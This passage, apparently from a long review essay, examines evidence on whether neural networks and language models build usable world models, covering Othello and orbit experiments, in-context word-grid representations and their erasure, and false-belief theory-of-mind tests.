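On the lily pads, training on moves improved both scores for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell slightly. In Othello, training reduced D-IB for all five networks. The transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, also gained nothing on R-IB, so by this measure it would have done better without training on games. The researchers conclude that the networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks".

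Their own transfer experiment makes that conclusion look too strong. They fine-tuned the same types of network on three simple questions about the board, such as whether there are more black or white discs. Training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy on that question from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent, and on whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half from 85.5 to 96.5 per cent. All five networks improved on all three questions. A summary of the inductive bias scores correlated with accuracy on these questions (0.48 to 0.96), but five types of network are too few for a reliable correlation.

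The test's random labels may explain part of the contradiction. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represents the board square by square would tend to treat them alike. This tendency helps with counting discs but lowers D-IB, so a network that represents the board perfectly could still get a poor score. The scores also depend on the number of examples. Going from 100 to 500 raised the trained transformer's D-IB from 0.62 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.70 to 0.58.

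The untrained transformer may also have had an easy way to tell boards apart. The inputs came from 210 openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders, so that networks couldn't succeed just by detecting which moves had occurred. But the inputs also included the shorter beginnings of these openings, most of which differ in which squares are full. A network could therefore distinguish many of the boards without working out any disc's colour.

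### Boards with the same legal moves

The networks might generalise from the part of the board that matters for the next move rather than from the full board. Two different Othello boards can have exactly the same legal moves, much as both junctions in the one-way town allowed a turn north or east. To test this, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, which means they were more likely to confuse those boards.

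The researchers also fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The researchers describe the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

Training on next moves most directly rewards a network for the distinctions that affect the next move. But a disc that makes no difference now can matter ten moves later, so a network that discarded information about it would eventually make mistakes. The linear probes on Othello-GPT found nearly every disc. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, so a network that treats similar boards alike would show some of the same gap.

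These results are compatible with the earlier edits to Othello-GPT's board. The edits showed that a network can use a board to choose moves, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether a network can use its board in a new task after few examples. The evidence on that is mixed, since the networks did poorly with random labels and much better with questions about the discs.

### Ellipses instead of forces

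In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for the orbit network's failure. They first suspect the division of space into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. When the researchers trained linear probes on the learned vectors of Vafa's network, they got an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates. The probes recovered the rough layout of space but not the details, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

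An R² of 0.86 would be good for a map of the world in Llama-2, but calculating a force requires accurate distances. Every bin still has its own vector, so the information about position is preserved. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. The network's accurate predictions show that it could use the tokens well enough for its original task.

Using fewer bins improves the map. In experiments with simple waves in one dimension, the error followed the formula

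1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But bins that are too wide make the predictions imprecise.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this too and got worse results than with tokens, apparently because small errors build up when a network predicts many steps in a row from its own output, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much more robust. With the right amount of noise, they outperformed networks that used tokens at every training set size.

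These networks still didn't represent forces precisely if they could see a long stretch of the orbit. Newton's laws make a long history unnecessary, since for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends on the force. Liu and colleagues compared networks that could see 100 positions with networks that could see only two. They trained linear probes to read the force and also the shape of the ellipse, which they described by the lengths of its two axes and a vector for its direction and elongation.

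| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Networks with contexts of intermediate length fell between the two. The two kinds differ in degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that each network also contains much information about the other description. Without edits to the activations, these results show what can be decoded from the networks but not whether the networks use it. The network whose context holds two positions plausibly does use the force, because it needs something equivalent to an acceleration to predict the bend in the path.

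The Keplerian network predicted better because it was less sensitive to errors in individual positions. For example, if a planet moves in a straight line and its last two positions are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the estimated distance per step is wrong by 0.02. After 50 steps, the predicted position is wrong by about 1, which is comparable to the size of the orbits in this simulation. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out most of their errors, and the ellipse then limits where the planet can be at any later time. Training for accurate predictions therefore favours fitting ellipses over computing forces, as long as every orbit is an ellipse.

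Liu and colleagues describe even the Newtonian network's knowledge as "implicit". Researchers can use a probe to read the force from its activations, but they have to know in advance what to look for, and the network doesn't output Newton's equations. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so it is unclear whether the network could use the force in a new task. Their simulation also used the same star for every orbit, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass. The plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* on the ICML website suggests that assumptions like those built into the network may be essential for "genuine scientific understanding", which goes further than this evidence.

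### Data that never required a force

The ellipse was also enough to predict everything in Vafa's original experiment, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated their positions by solving Kepler's equation. Newton's law explains much more than ellipses, but the training data contained only ellipses. A better test would use planets heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits noticeably, so that a network that only fitted ellipses would make bad predictions. The failure shows that a network can learn to predict ellipses without gaining a usable concept of force, but networks might still learn forces when their predictions depend on them.

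The choice of description also affects the orbit version of the inductive bias probe. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse, its direction and its orbital period can calculate its position, its velocity and the mass of its star, so the Keplerian description contains nearly the same information as the Newtonian one. But the labels in the test are linear functions of Newton's quantities, and those quantities are not linear functions of Kepler's, so a network with a complete Keplerian model could do badly. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a world model the researcher specifies, and several descriptions may fit the same network. This objection is weaker for the experiment with our own solar system, where the correct answer is an arrow towards the Sun. Any network that represents a planet's position should be able to learn that from a few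 examples.

Later networks have predicted force directions more accurately while still using tokens. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks of about the same size on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 known forces per orbit. They scored each predicted direction by the cosine of its angle to the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.337. The average rose to 0.544 when the network predicted positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its representation of each planet changes over time. The modified network also did better than the ordinary one when the star's mass was doubled, without further training.

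These scores come from a single training run, and 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, a large error when the correct direction is always towards the star. Another version, which used the distances and relative motion between the bodies, predicted positions with less than half the error of the version that was best at forces. Here too, how accurately a network predicted orbits was a poor guide to how well it learned forces.

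Other networks have come closer to a physicist's method. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but the network's designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which transformers trained on oscillators, such as weights on springs, computed a matrix exponential. This is the standard way to calculate a later state of such a system directly from the current one. The study used causal tests as well as correlations, which makes it a useful counterexample to the idea that transformers trained on motion learn only shortcuts. But these oscillators are mathematically simpler than orbits, because each new state is a linear function of the last.

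### Language models and disguised laws

None of these networks can read or write English, but in an appendix Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces only "outcomes". Symbolic regression on the predictions for five solar systems gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

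The researchers call this a small-scale experiment, and it supports very little. In several of the systems the force hardly changed during the observations, so a formula that left out distance could still come close to most of the values. The models also had to write out all 450 numbers in one answer. They could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but here they had to realise that it applied to the unnamed quantity. Most of their predictions were poor, which suggests that they didn't realise this or that they failed to carry out the calculation.

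Some readers drew much broader conclusions. The Algorithmic Bridge claimed in the full headline of *Harvard and MIT Study* that "AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries", and the article discusses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. MIT also posed a question about large language models in the title of its article, though most of the evidence came from small networks trained on a single domain. Vafa was more careful in that article. He said the question was whether AI systems had moved from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they are capable of doing so.

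In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha describes a more direct comparison with Kepler. Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a fixed star, as seen from a planet like Earth. The prompt said that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and that the underlying model was simple and almost geometrical. In 67 minutes, ChatGPT found the length of the Mars-like planet's year and considered the sum of two circular motions, which amounts to planets circling a sun, but it didn't arrive at ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes on the data and agreed that the claim was well supported.

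ChatGPT was certainly trained on text about Kepler's ellipses, so the trial shows that a model can fail to recognise a law it has learned when the data is disguised. But this was a single attempt, and Panchekha admits that the task may have been too hard. The observations were angles on the sky, which the prompt didn't mention, so the model had to work out the geometry of the measurements before it could find the shape of the orbits.

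Newer models do much better when they can run their own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or forces that change over time. A model chooses where to place particles, sees how they move and can fit the constants in a proposed law. After several rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10 per cent and a score of at least 0.9 for its explanation, which another language model grades using an expert's instructions.

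| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly results on older models go out of date. Because the laws are unfamiliar, a model can't pass by recognising a textbook case. Even the best models usually failed in worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions, often because they hadn't run the experiments that would have revealed these features.

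Here too, better predictions did not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, even as its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as settling on a law early and adjusting its constants instead of reconsidering it. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both measures with more rounds. It passed more worlds than GPT-5.5, although its average explanation score was only slightly higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.59.

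Success in these worlds also differs from what Vafa's team looked for in the orbit network. The models write their law down as text and code, which they can check against new data and revise. They can then apply the law to new particles by running the program, whether or not their activations contain anything like it.

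## Grids learned from the prompt but often left unused

The networks that learned Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits did so during training. A language model can also learn the structure of an unfamiliar domain from a single prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It is a good way to test access because researchers can invent a small world that appears nowhere in the training data, then check whether the model's activations encode it and what the model can do with it.

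Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), made such worlds out of ordinary words. They placed 16 words at random on a grid like this one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

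Words next to each other in a row or column are neighbours. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The prompt is a long walk and doesn't mention a grid. The model has to predict the next word, which after "opera" could be "egg", "plane" or "mango". The usual meanings of the words don't help with this prediction.

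Llama 3.1 8B's predictions improved sharply once the walk was long enough. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. In another test, they arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

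The new structure doesn't always replace the old one. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest directions still showed the normal order of the week, and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled order, so someone who looked only at the usual two-dimensional plot would have underestimated what it had learned.

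### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the activations match a grid, Park and colleagues used *Dirichlet energy*. If hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, then

energy = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j

The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose the world is just the top row of the grid, with neighbouring pairs apple–bird, bird–car and car–egg, and each word's vector is a single number. The last column of the table gives the energy divided by the sum of squared distances between all six pairs of words.

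| Arrangement | apple | bird | car | egg | Energy | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Scrambled and shrunk | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 | 0.14/0.20 = 0.70 |
| All the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The last two rows show why the raw energy can mislead. It falls whenever all the vectors move closer together, and it reaches zero if they are identical, even though identical vectors contain no information about the row. Park and colleagues ruled out this trivial solution because the words stayed distinct in their plots and standardising the activations gave similar, though noisier, results.

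The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also compared Llama with a model that copies a word's neighbours from earlier in the prompt. With 25 words, the probability that a given word has appeared after 50 steps is 1 − (24/25)⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent, by their formula, so a perfect copier would improve very quickly. Llama improved slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out perfect copying after one or two sightings, but not a copying mechanism that needs more repetitions.

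### Copying without a map

Andy Arditi proposed such a mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An *induction circuit* is a well-known mechanism in language models that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In a random walk, whatever followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple", so the circuit always gives a valid answer without any map.

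The circuit has two kinds of attention head, which are separate units within the attention mechanism. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activations for the word after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Arditi switched off the heads that most clearly behaved in these ways and measured how much probability Llama 3.1 still gave to valid words:

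| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid visible in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

The third row is evidence against the idea that the grid drives the predictions, since the grid was still there when accuracy had fallen by more than half. Arditi suggested that the grid comes from previous-token heads, which mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. After enough steps, the average activations for neighbours such as "apple" and "bird" each contain some of the other's, so the two become similar. To test this, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced a clear picture of the grid.

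Arditi acknowledges a weakness in this explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, but the grid appears only after many words. The simple simulation also leaves out the way real attention heads transform the information they copy.

Some evidence suggests that the grid does affect predictions. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues edited the activations for the last word of the walk so that they matched another word's position along the first two directions. On a grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time after the edit, compared with 17 per cent without it. Matching three directions raised this to 68 per cent. But the edit may also have made the activations resemble the other word itself, in which case an induction circuit would have looked up that word's neighbours.

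Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found that the activations represented the two layouts in separate directions. They also took the last word's activations from a prompt with one layout and inserted them into a prompt with the other. When they did this in late layers, the model favoured neighbours from the first layout, even for pairs of words that had never been next to each other in the receiving prompt. But those pairs presumably did occur in the source prompt, so the inserted activations may already have contained a prediction copied from it. Adding one general "grid minus ring" direction, which can't carry the answer for a particular word, produced 45 per cent of the full difference between the layouts, while random directions had almost no effect. Adding this direction worked less well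 for unseen pairs, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the layout operate together.

The clearest evidence against pure copying comes from Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each position on their hidden 4 × 4 grid had four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and each step of the walk showed one of the four at random. The researchers left out all transitions between certain pairs of words, so a particular animal might never appear next to a particular food, even though other animals and foods did. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, still favoured the missing transitions over invalid ones, though less strongly than transitions it had seen. An induction circuit that matches exact words couldn't produce this result, but one that treats related words as interchangeable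 might, and the study included no interventions to test that explanation.

### A few tokens between the walk and the answer

All these experiments had models predict the next word in a walk, the task in which the grid formed. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the grid after a short interruption or for another purpose. They studied OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The words lay on 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grids, or on lines of 16 or 25 positions. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

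In the *prefilled* condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was part of the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The correct answers were the same, but in the instruction condition several formatting tokens came between the walk and the prediction. Over 1,000 random arrangements of the words, models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled to do so in the instruction condition.

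The models encoded the grid about equally well in both conditions, but in the instruction condition they failed to use it a few tokens later. Lepori and colleagues compared the Dirichlet energy in the two conditions, along with the correlation between the words' distances in the activations and their distances on the grid. Both measures were about equal, with a slight advantage for the instruction condition. Longer walks didn't help the models use the grid.

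Induction circuits offer a simple explanation for the gap. At the end of a prefilled walk, the current token is a word such as "opera", and the circuit can look up which words followed it earlier in the prompt. In the instruction condition, the current token is a formatting mark, which has no neighbours to look up. If this explanation is right, the models may have succeeded in the prefilled condition by copying, without using the grid there either.

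### Two steps down the grid

Lepori and colleagues' second test, *adaptive world modeling*, is harder to pass by copying. The prompt contains a random walk followed by examples of a rule that links positions on the grid. If the rule is "move two rows down", the examples on the grid above could include apple → box and bird → sand. The model then gets a new word, such as "plane", and should answer "code". The prompt never states the rule, and "plane" and "code" are never next to each other in a walk. The researchers also tested a one-step rule and, on 5 × 5 grids, a rule that combined two steps in one direction with one step in the other.

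The open models were right about 40 per cent of the time on 4 × 4 grids, for both the one-step and the two-step rule. That sounds far better than guessing among 16 words, but simple strategies come close. For the one-step rule, naming any word that appeared next to the given one would be right 33 per cent of the time. For the two-step rule, a model could eliminate words. The 4 × 4 grid has only eight valid pairs, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one of them. The prompt showed six pairs, which used up 12 words, and the question used another. If the examples were

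apple → box, bird → sand, car → sun, egg → mango, house → rock, milk → math

and the question was "plane", only "opera", "code" and "phone" would be left. A model that noticed that no word ever appears twice could choose among these three and be right a third of the time, without knowing anything about the grid.

A model might do poorly on this test because it did not encode the grid, did not work out the rule from the examples, or could not connect the two. The activation measurements are evidence against the first explanation. To test the second, Lepori and colleagues gave the models the grid coordinates of every word and kept the examples the same. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on 4 × 4 grids with both rules. The models could therefore often work out the rule when the layout was available as text.

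The remaining possibility is that the models fail to connect the walk with the examples. Lepori and colleagues compared the activations for words in the walk with those for the same words in the examples. The Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, so the grid was less clear at the point in the prompt where the models had to use it. The researchers also gave the models three complete rounds of walk and examples on the same grid before the question, in case the models had not linked the examples to the walk, but the results were still poor.

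Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert". They infer this from the models' failures, without editing or erasing the grid to test whether it affects the answers. A model might use the grid a little and still usually get the answer wrong.

### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and written reasoning

Lepori and colleagues also gave the test to four leading models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike the open models, these write out their reasoning before they answer. A model could therefore list which words were neighbours, draw the grid in its own text and count two rows down, even if it could not use the grid in its activations.

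Some of these models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the layout, both Gemini models reached the highest possible accuracy. They could learn the rule and apply it to a written grid, so their difficulty was in turning the walk into a grid they could use.

The researchers then asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Most answers were marked correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted separately to grade them, accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. These descriptions therefore don't show that the models could report the layout they needed. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples moved from one position to another, made them more accurate on the rules but still not perfect.

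Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when Lepori and colleagues limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, the lowest setting available, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often did much better when they switched its reasoning off, especially at predicting the next word on lines. They speculate that without written reasoning Flash had to rely on its activations, which may have been more accurate than what it wrote. They couldn't check this because these models' activations aren't public.

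### Demonstrations from other grids

Kohsei Matsutani and colleagues improved performance by changing only the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, they placed up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration has its own walk, its own examples of the two-step rule and a final question with the correct answer. The words change positions every time, so the model can't reuse an answer from an earlier grid. The three rounds that Lepori and colleagues had tried without success all used the same arrangement of words.

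Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in nine models from seven families, on five kinds of grid. These included a grid with diagonal links and one whose edges wrap around, so that the last column is next to the first. Demonstrations helped even when they used different kinds of grid from the one in the question.

The demonstrations did not noticeably improve the grid that the models formed from the final walk. The models encoded it about as well when they couldn't answer the question as when they could. Matsutani and colleagues tested this with a probe that places each word at a point, usually in two dimensions, and predicts that two words are neighbours if their points are close together. The probe was about equally accurate with any number of demonstrations, and the normalised Dirichlet energy stayed almost the same.

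But the demonstrations changed where in the activations the grid was. With more demonstrations, the activations for all the words shifted together, almost at right angles to the plane that contained the grid. The angle alone means little, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. But probes trained without demonstrations also worked poorly on prompts with them, and vice versa, which is stronger evidence. The probe depends only on the distances between words, so moving them all by the same amount can't affect it. The directions that encode the grid must therefore have changed as well, while the arrangement of the words relative to one another stayed about the same.

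The demonstrations also reduced the Dirichlet energy of the words in the examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the grid unclear. In the middle and later layers, the token just before the answer attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples. Both changes would make it easier for the model to combine the grid with the rule.

### Erasing the grid

To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions found by the probe from the activations for the words in the final walk. They then trained a new probe to find whatever remained and removed those directions too, repeating this up to 20 times. As a control, they made equally large changes along random directions. They measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell. A drop of 0.13 means that the answer lost about 12 per cent of its probability.

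Averaged over the five kinds of grid, their results for three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 are:

| Model | No demonstrations, grid erased | No demonstrations, random directions erased | 16 demonstrations, grid erased | 16 demonstrations, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
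| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the grid did less damage than erasing random directions in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and grid. This supports Lepori and colleagues' claim of inertness more directly than their own experiments do. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the grid did more damage than erasing random directions in nine of the 15. The damage from erasing the grid, relative to erasing random directions, was greater with demonstrations than without them in all 15 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

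Much of that increase came from the control, however. Random erasure did less harm with demonstrations in every combination, perhaps because they made the models' answers more robust in general. The damage from erasing the grid rose in only eight combinations and fell in seven. The strongest evidence of greater reliance on the grid comes from the 14-billion-parameter model, where erasing it had almost no effect without demonstrations and a small but clear effect with them. The experiment supports the view that demonstrations make models rely on the grid more, but the grid accounts for only a modest part of their answers.

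### Access that depends on the prompt

A grid can be inert after one prompt and partly used after another, so whether a model has access to it depends on the prompt. Lepori and colleagues define inertness relative to a context, and the experiments with demonstrations show why this matters. In those experiments, the model's ability to answer changed even though the weights and the final walk stayed the same and the probe read the grid equally well. A model that succeeds after 32 demonstrations may therefore do worse when a user only describes a new situation, which is how most people use a chatbot.

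Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations also helped models choose actions on websites, pick legal moves in Othello, and solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. But the researchers probed and erased representations only in the word-grid task. In the other tests, the demonstrations might have helped mainly by showing what a good answer looks like.

### Newer models and elimination

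Demonstrations can also teach a model to answer by elimination. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about which words are next to each other but leaves the examples intact. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. Much of their improvement therefore came from learning that the answer is always a word the examples haven't used yet, which doesn't require the grid.

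Elimination alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy. On 4 × 4 grids, it leaves three candidates, so guessing among them gives the right answer a third of the time. When models chose one of the three, demonstrations raised their accuracy above one third, modestly for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and much more for larger models.

Three newer closed models, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, gave the strongest results. The researchers told them to reply with one word, limited the reply to 16 tokens and set written reasoning to "none", or to "low" for Gemini. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1 Terra answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The closed models also did clearly worse with a shuffled walk, so they were using the order of the words. Since GPT-6.1 Terra had no room to draw the grid in text, it must have worked out the relevant part of the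 layout in its activations. Outside researchers can't examine those activations, so they don't know whether the model uses a grid like the one in Llama 3.1 or finds a two-step path through pairs of words it has seen together.

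## False-belief stories and the claim that models track other minds

The grids in the last experiments described where words were in relation to one another. The state of a story also includes what each character believes, which may differ from what is true. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*. Their best-known test of it since the 1980s has been the false-belief task. In 2023, results on this task led to the claim that theory of mind had emerged in language models.

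### Sean's book

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes one version of the task. Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The question is where he will look for the book.

The right answer is the box. A child who says "the basket" has only reported where the book is. To say "the box", the child must separate Sean's belief from their own knowledge, which children usually learn to do between the ages of four and six. Psychologists take success as evidence that a child has a model of other minds and can use it to predict what people will do. A child who always named the first location would also be right, so researchers add a control story in which Sean watches Anna move the book and the right answer is the basket.

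Trott and colleagues wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192. They varied whether the character saw the object being moved, which location the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence was about where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "goes to get" it. GPT-3 gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one 74.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also recruited 1,156 people to read one story each. Of the 613 who remained after attention checks and other exclusions, 82.7 per cent answered correctly. When the researchers instead included everyone who had named one of the two locations, the figure was 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's.

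GPT-3 was therefore sensitive to what the character knew, but less so than the attentive readers. The wording also affected it, independently of what Sean knew. It leaned towards the first location after "thinks" and towards the true one after "goes to get". Trott and colleagues suggest GPT-3 may have learned from text that writers tend to use "thinks" for false beliefs. They leave open whether success on the task would mean a model represents beliefs or that the task is a poor test of whether it does.

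### The claim of emergence

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. He argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously from training on language, and that anyone who disagreed would have to accept that the tests psychologists had used for decades don't measure it.

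The version published in 2024 tested 11 models on 40 tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier version's score, because the 2024 version counted a task as solved only if the model also answered control stories correctly.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's original stories. In the first, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 per cent to Sam believing that the bag contains chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 gave 98 per cent to John thinking that the cat is in the basket. Both answers are right, but they stayed almost the same when the changes made them wrong:

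| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to say chocolate | 98% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% |
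| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

Some results were less clear. When the text said that Sam was delighted and "loves eating" something, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, at 58 per cent. Ullman first reported the opposite because the prompt accidentally contained an extra space.

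### What an altered story can show

A system that tracks beliefs should change its answer when a change affects what a character sees, hears or does. It should keep its answer when the change is only to names, the order in which the text mentions the locations, or spacing. The table compares three ways of answering questions about the cat:

| Method | Original story | John watches the move | Transparent containers | Question about Mark |
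|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track each person's belief | basket | box | box | box |
| Say where the cat is | box | box | box | box |
| Say "basket" if the cat moved while someone was away | basket | box | basket | basket |

GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's questions fit the last method, which follows the plot of the familiar task. But the second method, which ignores beliefs, would also pass every altered story about the cat, so altered stories work as a test only when used alongside the originals.

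Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument works only if the failure is in the ability being tested, but a story about a transparent bag also tests other things.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which GPT-4 went wrong. They used 14 stories about labelled transparent containers and added one missing inference at a time, collecting 20 answers for each version:

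| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| The character looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| The character looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| The character looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at the contents will recognise them. The word "transparent" was apparently not the problem. But the last version almost states that the character knows what is in the container, and working out what people know from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind. The failure is therefore still relevant to whether GPT-4 tracks other minds.

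People find some of these stories difficult too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that people and models got nearly everything right on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. They then gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a theory of mind. But the models still did significantly worse than the people, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

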